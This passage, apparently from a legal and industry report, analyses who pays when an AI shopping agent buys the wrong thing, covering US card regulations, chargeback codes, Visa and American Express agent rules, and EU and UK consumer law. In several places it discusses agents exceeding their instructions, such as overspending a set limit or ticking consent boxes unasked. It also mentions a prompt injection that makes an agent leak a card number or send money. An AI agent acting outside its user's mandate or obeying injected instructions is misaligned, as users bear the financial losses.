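This helps more with a credit card than with a debit card. The exclusion in Regulation E applies to anyone the consumer gave the access device to, with or without authority to spend. The text of Regulation Z has no such exclusion, so a credit card user in Fowler's position could argue that the agent had no actual or implied authority. The issuer would probably answer that the agent had apparent authority, because the grocery service saw a logged-in customer with a saved card. It could also argue that the dozen eggs were a benefit to the user. It is unclear from either regulation's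 definition whether unwanted goods count as a benefit, so returning them would at least remove that argument.

Courts have read "benefit" broadly. In Citibank v. Gifesman, a 2001 Connecticut case, a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, he couldn't claim unauthorized use because he had profited from the arrangement, even though a different person may have made the charges.

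**The merchant may have known the limits.** Apparent authority requires the merchant to reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to make the purchase. A merchant that sees only an order and a valid token can reasonably believe this. But if it also has an AP2 Checkout Mandate that specifies red shoes, it can't reasonably believe that the agent may buy blue ones. Signed mandates could therefore give credit card users an argument that people who lend their card to a relative rarely have. The comment about people who exceed their authority would still be an obstacle, but a court might read it as covering only cases in which the merchant didn't know the limits.

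**Someone may have hijacked the agent.** The comments on both the credit card and debit card regulations treat a payment as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. That should cover a criminal who uses a prompt injection to make the agent reveal its card number and then spends with it. It's harder to call the payment unauthorized if the injection makes the agent itself send the money, because the criminal never holds the card. The credit card comment is broader on this point, since it includes anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud." A credit card user can rely on those words, while a debit card user has to argue that the criminal in effect started the transfer.

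**US law may not yet settle which agent mistakes a consumer can reverse.** The payments company Chargeflow said in November 2026 that it had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents, and that the test of implied or apparent authority had not yet been applied to them. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) describes withdrawing nearly 70 guidance documents as part of a deregulatory agenda, so new guidance on agents does not seem imminent. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) responded to a request from Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, about how current federal law applies to AI in finance.

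The existing comments lean toward Goodwin's view, although the CFPB's examples involve relatives and coworkers, who are imperfect comparisons for AI agents. A cardholder can choose a trustworthy brother and ask him to repay the $300, but a user can't inspect an AI model and may not be able to recover anything from the company behind it. That is a good reason to change the rule, but until a court or regulator does, users should assume they will pay for purchases outside their instructions. They have the best chance of reversing a charge if they paid by credit card and never allowed the agent to buy anything.

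The issuer bears the burden of proving that a charge was authorized, and this could help users whose platform kept poor records. But if Goodwin's argument is right, the issuer only has to prove that the user gave the agent access, which is much easier than proving what the user asked for.

An ordinary investigation would also tend to go against the user. The CFPB's suggested steps for checking a claim of unauthorized use include comparing the charge with the consumer's earlier purchases and checking whether the goods went to the consumer's home. A thief's purchases often look odd on both counts, but an agent's mistake looks like normal shopping because the agent orders the kind of thing the user buys and sends it to the user's address. The issuer can also ask what the user knows about who made the charge, and an honest user would have to say that their own agent did.

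### Debit, credit and business cards compared

Businesses have fewer rights. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover a company's debit card. Regulation Z is also mostly limited to consumer credit, but its rules on unauthorized use apply to business credit cards too, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*.

A small company gets the same $50 cap as a consumer. But if an issuer provides 10 or more cards for a company's employees, the two can agree that the company will be liable for more. This exception doesn't apply if the company is clearly too small to need 10 employee cards, for example if it has only three employees. Agents aren't employees, so a company with three employees and 50 virtual credit cards for its agents should keep the cap, though this is an inference from a rule that the CFPB wrote before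 companies gave cards to software.

The rules on goods not delivered as agreed and on claims against the issuer don't cover business purchases. When a banker asked how to handle billing errors on business cards, BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) referred them to the card issuer's own rules.

| Kind of failure | Consumer debit card | Consumer credit card | Business credit card |
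|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized charge | Covered, but the user may lose $50, $500 or more, depending on when they report it | Covered above $50, and usually in full online | Same as a consumer card, unless a company with 10 or more employee cards agreed otherwise |
| Merchant failure | Wrong amounts and double charges only | Covered if the goods don't arrive or differ from the order; defects only under stricter conditions | No right under Regulation Z; depends on the issuer's rules |
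| Purchase outside the instructions | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, with a better case if the user never allowed a purchase | Probably not covered |
| Misjudged purchase | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The table leaves out commercial payment orders and wire transfers, which fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even from a payment it didn't authorize. A company that gives its agent the credentials for this procedure therefore takes a much larger risk than one that gives its agent a card.

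In Wagman's example of the $5,000 vacation, paying by credit card would have helped with only one of the mistakes. The wrong weekend and the distant hotel are not billing errors, because the user's agent booked them. But if the airline's agent hid the loss of the checked bags, the user could claim that the airline didn't deliver the service as agreed. The user could also assert the airline's breach of contract against the card issuer, if the booking met the conditions on distance and unpaid balance. A fraud claim wouldn't qualify under this second rule, which excludes torts (wrongs outside a contract). With a debit card, the user would have no right under Regulation E, even over the bags.

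A flight can also meet every written condition and still be useless. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a connection with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any instruction to book a flight implies that the passenger must be able to catch it, so the purchase was outside the instructions and not just misjudged. The argument is sensible, but it does little to help the user against the bank, because purchases outside the instructions are probably not covered either. It would be more useful in a dispute with the agent platform.

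These federal rights set a minimum that card network rules can add to but not reduce. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* mentions network rules that count 60 days from the transaction instead of the statement, or let a bank send the customer to the merchant before investigating. For debit card errors under Regulation E, the bank has to follow the more generous federal rule. A user whose bank rejects a report of theft as too late should therefore check which deadline the bank applied.

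### A rule for typing errors

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, looks more promising because its drafters expected software to make contracts. Most states have adopted it, though New York has not. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review, and that definition easily includes an AI agent.

The Act mostly works against the user, though. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So the user can't reverse a purchase just because no human read the airline's conditions.

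Section 10 contains an exception for individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a customer types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site accepts the order without giving the customer a chance to correct the mistake. The customer can undo the order by promptly telling the shop and taking reasonable steps to return the goods, as long as the customer hasn't used or otherwise benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

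This rule is a poor fit for a purchase by the user's own agent. It covers errors that an individual makes while dealing with the other party's software. Here the agent made the error by choosing the wrong filter, and the user was dealing with the agent, which dealt with the shop. If the shop also uses an AI agent, no individual took part in the order.

A user could try to get around this by arguing that the agent is the platform's electronic agent, not the user's. Someone who accidentally told it to buy 11 filters would then have made an error in dealing with the platform, and Section 10 might let them take back that instruction. But the agent placed a separate order with the shop, and no human made a typing error in that order, so the shop would still expect payment for 11 filters.

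Even if a court accepted a broader reading, the approval screen would often defeat the claim. Section 10 helps only if the software gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A user who reviewed the cart and confirmed it with a fingerprint had that opportunity. If the agent bought without asking, the shop can still argue that its own confirmation page, which the agent clicked through, provided one. The exception is therefore most useful to a person who orders directly from a merchant's chatbot, whereas in the usual case the consumer's own agent places the order.

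When section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. Buyers can seldom cancel a contract because of their own mistake unless the seller knew or should have known about it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop ought to suspect a mistake when a household orders 400 refrigerator filters, but it has no reason to suspect one when the order is for a single filter of the wrong model.

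### Claims against the agent platform

If neither the bank nor the merchant has to return the money, the user can try to recover it from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers disputes between users and these companies the main legal risk in agent payments, because the federal rules don't settle them. Courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and which records exist. A user with the chat history and a signed mandate could do well, since the dispute would be about the instructions.

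For most purchases, suing the agent's provider wouldn't be worth the cost. The Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium in fall 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Participants doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against agent providers, because legal fees can be substantial and most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. They also doubted that consumers could get better terms by contract, since few people read the terms and fewer can negotiate them.

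Government action could avoid the problem of small claims. Participants suggested that regulators might treat a platform as deceptive if it claims to act for the consumer while secretly favoring someone else. That could cover an agent that steers users toward a hidden business partner, but it would be much harder to apply to one that simply misreads a product page. Asking the shop to take back a wrong $38 filter is still likely to be quicker than any of these legal claims.

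## Who pays under card-network rules when an agent gets it wrong?

If the shop refuses to take back the filter, the user can ask the card issuer for a chargeback under the card network's rules. The merchant pays for most successful complaints, and the issuer pays for some frauds. The user is supposed to pay for the agent's own mistakes, but the merchant may end up paying because contesting a small chargeback often costs more than the refund. The company that runs the agent normally pays nothing.

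### From the complaint to the final decision

The user first tells the issuer what went wrong, and some complaints end there. Visa's Order Insight service gives the issuer details of the order, and a user who has forgotten it may recognize it when the issuer reads them out. Merchants can also use the service to warn the issuer that a claim looks doubtful. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), alert services such as Verifi and Ethoca notify the merchant of a complaint in time for it to refund the $38 before a formal chargeback.

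If nobody settles the matter, the issuer usually credits the user and files a dispute. The network takes the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant and normally adds a fee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes this order for unauthorized charges. The issuer reimburses the cardholder first, then passes the loss to the acquirer and then the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorized the payment.

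The merchant can accept the loss or answer with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the evidence doesn't persuade the issuer, the issuer and the merchant's bank make a last attempt to settle, known as pre-arbitration. After that, one of them can ask the network to decide.

| Stage | Usual time limit | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|---|
| The user complains and the issuer files a dispute | 120 days from the sale, or from delivery for most complaints about goods | The user, then the issuer once it credits the account |
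| The network reverses the payment | None for the parties | The acquirer briefly, then the merchant |
| The merchant answers | 30 days at Visa and 45 at Mastercard, less the time the acquirer needs | Usually still the merchant |
| Pre-arbitration | 30 to 45 days for each step | Whichever side holds the loss at that point |
| Arbitration by the network | A short filing period, then the network's decision | The loser, who also pays the network's fees |

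These are the networks' long-standing general limits, but some disputes can have different ones. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, warns that public rulebooks are only snapshots, because bulletins, regional variations and contracts also apply. Visa leaves some details out of the public edition of its rules. A user shouldn't rely on the full 120 days, because the federal deadline for reporting an error is usually earlier.

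Arbitration fees run to several hundred dollars, so a dispute over a $38 filter almost never gets that far. In practice, the case ends when the merchant doesn't answer or when the issuer accepts the merchant's answer. If the issuer accepts it, it normally takes back the credit, and the user pays for the filter. If the merchant loses but has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss.

### Two kinds of complaint, and a mistake that fits neither

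Visa and Mastercard sort disputes by reason codes, which describe what the cardholder claims. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, from a technology company's newsletter, reports that neither network's public guide has a code for an agent's mistake. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* says the same of Mastercard's guide from May 2026. The user or the issuer therefore has to fit the mistake into a category meant for human buyers.

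Visa's code 10.4 and Mastercard's 4837 are for online fraud, where the cardholder claims that someone else made the purchase without permission. They fit cases where a thief takes over the user's account or steals a card number from the agent.

Visa's dispute code 13.3 covers goods that arrive defective or don't match the merchant's description. Mastercard's 4853 covers these complaints and several others, including goods that never arrive, for which Visa has a separate code. The cardholder normally has to try to return the goods or settle with the merchant before disputing the charge. These codes apply if the merchant's page described a filter for one refrigerator and the box contains a filter for another.

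A misjudged purchase is neither fraud nor the shop's fault. Suppose the user asked for "a replacement filter" and the agent ordered one that doesn't fit. There was no fraud, because the user let the agent buy a filter, and the shop did nothing wrong, because it described the filter correctly. The same is true of Goodwin's traveler with an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, since the airline sold the connection it advertised.

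The user may still file a complaint under 13.3, because it is the nearest category, and the issuer may pass it on. The shop should win if it answers with the product page and the order. But if it doesn't answer, the user keeps the money even though the complaint had no merit.

A purchase outside the user's instructions is harder to classify. A user who asked for red shoes and received blue ones might call the purchase fraud, because nobody had permission to buy blue shoes, or "not as described," although the shop described them as blue. Chargeflow puts a wrong item, quantity or price under the chargeback codes for goods if the cardholder accepts that the agent placed the order. Chargeflow says the merchant then pays unless it can show that the order matched both the listing and the mandate.

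If issuers apply that test, a mandate helps the merchant only when the agent followed it. That seems fair to a merchant that could have checked the mandate before shipping, but not to one that never saw it.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's work before payment, also argues that card disputes don't cover an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest seller. Since nobody knows how often this happens, its simulation uses error rates from 0.5% to 20% and assumes a loss of $200 per bad purchase. With the language model Mistral Large as the baseline, losses per 10,000 purchases range from about $8,700 to $347,000, which implies that about 87% of the bad purchases went through. The losses fall to zero with *RAILS*'s own checks, though such checks also block some purchases that should go ahead. The simulation leaves out disputes after purchase, so it overstates the loss to someone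 who pays by card and can return the goods.

### When the issuer carries the fraud loss

If a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant normally bears the loss. The merchant can avoid this with 3-D Secure, a system that lets the card's issuer check during checkout that the buyer is the cardholder. If the buyer passes the check and the cardholder later reports fraud, the issuer bears the loss because it confirmed the buyer's identity.

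Agents have trouble with this check. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the issuer's software analyzes up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer's device, location and behavior. An agent runs in a data center and doesn't type or touch a screen, so the software flags the payment as suspicious and requires proof that a person is present. The agent can't receive a code by text message or provide a fingerprint, so the payment times out.

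Merchants that charge a customer repeatedly can get around this by linking each later payment to an earlier one that the customer authenticated. Mastercard links them with a number called a Trace ID. But if the agent chooses a shop the user has never bought from, there is no earlier payment to link to.

Under the networks' agent programs, the user proves their identity when approving the card or the purchase, and the agent pays with a token that the network issued for it. Chargeflow says the issuer typically carries the fraud risk on such payments, and Reshmi Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, agrees. But Suresh points out in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that this result comes from existing rules for authenticated tokens, and that the networks haven't created a separate liability shift for agents. A signature that only identifies the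 agent doesn't move the loss to the issuer.

Who bears the loss from fraud can depend on how the agent pays. If a thief hijacks a user's account and buys a $38 filter with a properly authenticated token, the issuer should lose $38. If the thief's agent instead types the card number into the checkout page, the shop loses the filter and the $38, and probably pays a fee.

Authentication protects the merchant only against fraud claims. If the user admits that the agent made the purchase but says the filter is wrong, the dispute still goes to the merchant, no matter how well the issuer checked the buyer. On an authenticated purchase, the issuer is therefore better off if the complaint counts as a problem with the goods, while the merchant is better off if it counts as fraud. The issuer has a conflict of interest because it also chooses the category.

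| What happened | Likely complaint | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, with no authentication | Fraud (10.4 or 4837) | Merchant |
| Theft, with an authenticated token | Fraud (10.4 or 4837) | Issuer |
| Merchant failure | Goods (13.3 or 4853), or another code for non-delivery or a wrong amount | Merchant |
| Purchase outside the instructions | Fraud or goods, depending on what the user claims | Unsettled; Visa's rules point to the user |
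| Misjudged purchase | Usually goods, for lack of a better category | User if the merchant answers, otherwise the merchant |

### Visa's rules for agents

Visa released its framework for agents on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The rules are in section 4.1.23 of the October 24, 2026, edition. Chargeflow's summary describes a purchase from start to finish.

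Before an agent stores a card or acts on an instruction, its provider must get the cardholder's consent and check their identity (rule 4.1.23.3). Each instruction needs an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, using the token issued for this purpose (4.1.23.4). An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed (4.1.23.8). Repeat orders require consent, which lasts until it expires or the cardholder changes or cancels it (4.1.23.9).

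Goodwin adds that Visa requires these providers to register with the network and keep records of each transaction. Visa can also disqualify a provider from the program.

Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the provider does. TinyFish quotes it as treating the agent's action "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Taken literally, this rules out a fraud claim even if the agent ignored its instructions. If the cardholder allowed purchases up to $40 and the agent spent $60, the provider has broken Visa's rule about staying within the criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the $60.

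That reading may be too literal. Visa sets no dispute procedure for agents and doesn't say how an issuer should weigh the responsibility rule in a particular case. An issuer could decide that the rule covers only purchases the cardholder allowed, because the rest of the section requires the agent to stay within what the cardholder allowed. The words "any actions" in Chargeflow's summary make that hard to argue, but Visa hasn't published an example that settles it.

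It's also unclear how the rule would bind the user. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the banks and other financial institutions in its system, and cardholders don't sign it. The issuer would have to put the same responsibility in its contract with the customer. Banks have begun to take this position. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Customers still have their federal rights, but these probably don't cover payments by an agent that exceeded its authority.

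The responsibility rule applies to registered providers, but many agents aren't registered, including one that a user sets up at home and gives a card number to type into checkout pages. Disputes over such an agent's purchases follow the ordinary rules for online sales, under which the merchant bears fraud losses. A user with an unregistered agent may therefore find it easier to get a chargeback than a user who chose an agent with proper controls. The issuer might still reject the claim if it learns that the user gave the agent the card, but the merchant usually can't prove that the user did so.

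The 120 days for which providers must keep order confirmations can be too short for travel. Cardholders can usually dispute a service from the date it is provided, which may be months after the payment. If an agent books a family's July vacation in January, the provider could delete the confirmation in May, before the family discovers that the hotel is 40 minutes from the beach. Users can avoid this by saving their own copies of confirmations for anything booked far ahead.

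Even a complete confirmation shows only what the agent bought. TinyFish points out that neither network's public dispute guide has a place for the user's mandate or a record of how the agent interpreted it. An issuer that receives both may read them, but no rule specifies what they prove.

### What Mastercard leaves unsaid

Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard handles agents through programs such as Agent Pay, which gives registered agents their own payment tokens. Its Acceptance Framework lets merchants recognize these agents through the services that deliver their web pages, without writing new software.

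FBT Gibbons has to infer who pays in a dispute from rules on stored cards, authentication and ordinary complaints. Mastercard has no published rule like Visa's that makes the cardholder responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. That gives a Mastercard user more room to argue but doesn't guarantee a win, because the issuer could still decide that giving the agent the card was permission enough. Contracts for Agent Pay may also contain terms that the public rules don't.

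According to Chargeflow, EMVCo's draft framework would store what the consumer approved but doesn't address disputes or liability. Suresh expects that only the card networks can settle the question of liability on a large scale. Until they do, two people who give the same instruction to the same agent could get different results because one pays with Visa and the other with Mastercard.

### American Express's promised protection

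American Express, by contrast, promises to cover some of the agent's mistakes itself under Agent Purchase Protection, which it announced on April 14, 2026. The summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* require the agent to be registered with American Express and to use its developer kit. The agent must also send American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated, a record of what they agreed to buy.

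The protection covers purchases that differ from this record. The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, if possible. American Express promises to cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the mistake. If the user recorded the refrigerator's model number and the agent bought a filter for another model, the user would first try to return the filter. If the shop refunded the $38 but charged $7 for return shipping, the wording suggests that the user could claim the $7.

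In Wagman's story of the $5,000 vacation, the protection could cover the nonrefundable flights, but only if the approved record included the dates. The condition about returns allows for cases where a return is impossible, as it might be here. The hotel 40 minutes from the beach would qualify if the record specified a maximum distance. American Express may refuse a claim over a subjective or unverifiable request, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

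This makes the protection much stronger for purchases outside the user's instructions than for misjudged purchases within them. A user who approved a record with the wrong model number would also have no claim.

The protection doesn't appear to be in force yet, so a user who lets an agent shop with an American Express card today shouldn't count on it. In the spring of 2026, American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", with full terms and a list of registered agents to come later. Its technical specifications for registering agents and sending cart details were still under development. In mid-November, Chargeflow still cited only the announcement and found no detailed terms.

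The summary covers only US credit cards issued by two American Express companies, so it leaves out cards from other banks on the same network. American Express can also change the terms or limit agents' purchases at any time. But cardholders could use the protection without giving up the ordinary dispute process.

American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs the network and issues many of the cards, whereas Visa would need thousands of banks to agree. But American Express hasn't said whether it would pay for agents' mistakes itself or recover the money from merchants. If merchants had to pay, an honest shop would be charged for an error it couldn't have seen. It would be better for American Express to recover its costs from the agent's provider, which has some control over how often the agent makes mistakes.

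### What OpenAI's terms say about refunds

OpenAI makes no similar promise for ChatGPT Wallet. According to Chargeflow, under the Wallet terms OpenAI is not the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share Wallet records, which could help in a dispute, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The terms also limit the user's approval to the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen before checkout, and Wallet asks again if a key detail changes. If the user approved a $38 filter and the shop charged $48, the approval is evidence in the user's favor.

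OpenAI takes the same position in its guidance for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which names the seller as the merchant of record (the business that sells the goods and takes the payment). The seller handles refunds and chargebacks. Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol also keeps the seller as the merchant of record. At least under the card rules, the platform therefore owes nothing when a purchase goes wrong, even if its agent chose the product and filled the cart.

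Goodwin notes that following every network rule protects a provider from the network's fines but not from a customer's claim for breach of contract. Large merchants can also negotiate contracts that require the platform to repay them for its agent's errors, but small merchants seldom have the bargaining power to do so.

### What a dispute costs the merchant

In an invented example, a shop buys a filter for $22 and sells it for $38, and its processor charges $15 for each dispute. If the user keeps the filter and wins the chargeback, the shop loses $37, the cost of the filter plus the fee. It needs the gross profit from more than two further sales to recover that. If the user returns the filter in resalable condition, the shop loses only the fee and its handling costs.

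Contesting the dispute may not be worthwhile even when the shop is right. If the shop has a 60% chance of winning back $38, the expected gain is $22.80, and a case that takes an employee an hour could easily cost more. Suresh says merchants can often win when a shopper just dislikes what the agent bought, but that each case costs money to fight. So some users will get refunds that no rule entitles them to when an agent misjudges a purchase.

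Chargeflow is right that agents weaken the evidence merchants usually rely on in disputes, though it has an interest in making the problem look serious. It sells software that answers disputes for merchants and takes 25% of what it recovers. A merchant normally shows that the order came from the customer's device and location, after the customer browsed the site and filled a cart. When an agent places the order, the device and network address may belong to the agent platform, and the merchant may see no browsing.

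Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 lets a merchant contest a fraud claim by matching the disputed order to earlier ones the customer didn't dispute, using details such as the IP address, device and account. If thousands of an agent platform's users share an IP address, it is weak evidence that any one of them placed the order. The account may still help, so merchants have reason to ask agents to log in as the customer instead of checking out as a guest.

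Signed messages can replace some of the lost evidence. FBT Gibbons describes three signed parts in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. One shows that the network approved the agent, another links the agent to a customer's profile, and the last identifies the payment credential. Together they can show that a particular customer's agent placed the order, but not whether the customer asked for the item, so a merchant also needs the mandate.

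Merchants' own pages can also leave out information needed to verify an offer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* tried to check shopping instructions against what merchants publish. One sample instruction is to book a round trip for no more than $200, including a carry-on bag, with a full refund within 24 hours. In a pilot with four large merchants, none published enough to confirm that an offer met the instruction, because each left the total price or a refund term unclear. A wider automated test of 330 online merchants could determine the full price at only 18.

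The researchers don't claim that these gaps cause disputes, but a merchant that never stated the full price will struggle to prove that the agent accepted it. Goodwin recommends that merchants show their terms to the user before the agent completes the purchase. This would help both sides but make using an agent somewhat less convenient.

Weak evidence also encourages false claims. Suresh expects some shoppers to say that their agent "went rogue" when they have changed their minds, and says issuers tend to side with the cardholder when no signed record exists. Visa's responsibility rule lets the merchant contest such a claim if it can prove that the order came from a registered provider. But the merchant can use the same rule against an honest user whose agent did ignore its instructions. Comparing the order with the mandate would distinguish false claims from honest ones, so it would be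 a better basis for a decision than a rule that holds every cardholder responsible.

Chargeflow advises merchants who receive an early alert to check the order against the mandate themselves, refund it if it falls outside the mandate, and consider contesting the dispute if it falls within. A refund could be the quickest way for a user whose agent overstepped to get the money back, because the merchant can issue it without anyone deciding whether the purchase was fraud.

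### When a merchant has too many disputes

Networks also track how many disputes each merchant receives. Goodwin warns that a high rate can lead to penalties or to the merchant's processor dropping it. Disputes over agents' purchases count toward the total like any others, even if a vendor's guarantee repays the merchant for the chargeback.

The following example from Chargeflow uses invented numbers. Agents place 20% of a shop's orders, and customers dispute 6% of those. They dispute 0.6% of the remaining orders. The overall rate is:

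*0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 0.6% = 1.2% + 0.48% = 1.68%*

With 10,000 orders a month, that means 120 disputes from agents' orders and 48 from the rest. Agents account for a fifth of the orders but more than two thirds of the disputes. The overall rate would reach 1.5% if agents placed one order in six. If customers disputed only 3% of agents' orders, it would reach 1.5% when agents placed three orders in eight. A merchant has to measure its own dispute rate to know how close it is to 1.5%.

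Visa's threshold for merchants in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region has been 1.5% since April 1, 2026, but Visa calculates the rate differently. It adds fraud reports to disputes, applies various exclusions, and divides the result by the merchant's settled Visa sales in which the card wasn't present. The threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. A shop with 168 disputes and no separate fraud reports would need about 89,000 orders a month, at the same dispute rate, to reach that number.

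A small shop could fall under Mastercard's program long before it reached Visa's threshold. Mastercard's program covers merchants whose chargebacks in a month number 100 to 299 and equal 1.5% to 2.99% of the previous month's payments. The shop in the example would fall within this range if all its orders were on Mastercard cards, all 168 disputes became chargebacks and the previous month also had 10,000 payments.

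A merchant near the limit can refund complaints before they become chargebacks, even when it thinks it would win the dispute. It can also track each agent's orders separately, and Suresh suggests setting a price above which the agent must involve the user. That loses the merchant some sales, but a merchant that can't tell careful agents from careless ones may block them all.

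## Do European and British rules cover more?

European and British rules cover much more than US rules when an agent buys ordinary goods online, but little more when it books travel. Consumers in the EU and the UK can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent misread the request or the user worded it badly. Their rights against banks are also somewhat broader than in the US, though nobody wrote them with agents in mind.

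### Fourteen days, no reason needed

Article 9 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers a right of withdrawal (the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). The European consumer organization BEUC describes this as a right to cancel "for any reason without justification to the seller" (*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). Britain's version is in its Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013, which date from its time in the EU and still closely follow the directive.

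For goods, the 14 days run from delivery. The user can withdraw by telling the shop in any clear words, and since June 2026 EU law has required online shops to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. The user then has 14 more days to send the goods back. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing from the user, but it can hold the money until the goods arrive or the user proves they have been sent. The user pays the return postage unless the shop agreed to pay it or didn't tell the user about the cost.

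Suppose the agent buys the wrong refrigerator filter for €38 plus €5 for delivery, and returning it costs €7. The user gets €43 back but pays the €7 for the return. The shop loses the €5 delivery charge and the cost of handling the return, although it did nothing wrong.

The user can examine the goods roughly as a shopper would in a store. Using them more than that can reduce the refund, and opening a hygiene seal can end the right to return them. A water filter may well come in such a seal, so the user should check the model number on the box before opening it.

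The right to withdraw applies only when a consumer buys from a business. If the agent buys a cheaper filter from a private seller on a marketplace, the user has no right to withdraw. A company whose agent buys office supplies has no such right either. Telling the agent to buy only from businesses would therefore protect a consumer better than many spending rules.

A user also has to notice the mistake in time. If every order for a month has the wrong address or model number and the user checks only at the end, the period will have expired for about half of them.

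If a shop doesn't tell a consumer about the right to cancel, the consumer gets up to 12 extra months to use it. When an agent reads the shop's pages and the user never sees them, it's unclear whether the shop has informed the consumer, so the shop may face a longer cancellation period than it expects. A shop can guard against this by sending a confirmation email that explains the right and reaches the user personally.

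### What the user can't send back

The exceptions depend on the product:

| What the agent bought by mistake | Can the user withdraw? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shoes | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| Refrigerator filter | Yes, but perhaps not after opening a hygiene seal |
| Shoes made to the user's own design | No |
| Fresh groceries | No, if they spoil quickly |
| Subscription to an online service | Usually, within 14 days of signing up, though the user may owe something for the days used |
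| Film or game download | Not once it has started with the user's express consent |
| Hotel room or concert ticket for a set date | No |
| Flight | No, because the rules on withdrawal leave out passenger transport |

The exception for custom goods applies from the moment of the order. In a 2020 case about a fitted kitchen, the EU's Court of Justice held that the buyer couldn't withdraw even though the seller hadn't started making the kitchen. So if an agent orders a custom sofa in the wrong fabric, the user may be unable to cancel even a minute later.

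For downloads, the consumer must tick a box to agree to an immediate start and acknowledge that this ends the right to withdraw. If the agent ticked the box without asking, the user can argue that no consumer agreed. The shop would answer that the agent acted for the user. The user's argument seems reasonable, because the box is meant to make a person stop and think, but relying on it for an expensive purchase would be risky.

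### When is a payment unauthorized?

If the shop owes nothing, the user may still have a claim against the bank. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use the same test.

The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. It must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest. After a theft, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, but a customer who was grossly negligent with the card or its codes can be liable for all of it. Under US law, carelessness doesn't raise a consumer's liability.

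Under American rules, a debit card payment can't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the payer access to the card. PSD2 has no such rule, so a European in Fowler's position, who never asked the agent to buy the eggs, could say that nobody consented to the payment.

The bank would probably reply that the user consented in the agreed form, through a stored card or a token they had set up. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints against banks, has often applied apparent authority to customers who let someone else use their card or account. For credit cards, the customer's liability under the UK's Consumer Credit Act of 1974 also depends on whether the spender was acting, or should count as acting, as the customer's agent. Parliament meant a human agent, but the wording leaves room for a bank to apply it to software.

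If an agent buys something outside its instructions, the user therefore has an arguable case in Europe but would probably lose in the US. The case is strongest if the bank knew the limits. If a payment token came with a €40 ceiling and the bank let €60 through, the user never consented to €60 in the agreed form. If the limit appeared only in a chat with the agent, the bank has a good defense. When the agent misjudges a purchase, as with the wrong filter, the user did consent to the payment, so the law on unauthorized payments doesn't help.

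Another rule covers some payments that the user did authorize. If the shop triggers the payment and the user had not agreed to an exact amount, the user has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund when the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. This helps a user whose hotel charges unexpected extras to a stored card. It does little for a user whose agent accepts a high price, because the agent agreed to the exact amount before paying.

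### Proving who is paying when nobody is there

European and British law normally require strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer must pass two independent checks out of three kinds: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces a code tied to one amount and one payee, which becomes invalid if either changes.

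A user can easily meet this requirement when approving a finished cart, but not when telling an agent to buy shoes whenever the price drops below €100, because there is no final price yet and perhaps no shop. The agent has no fingerprint with which to approve the payment later.

The rules do contain exemptions, which the payment companies may use but don't have to:

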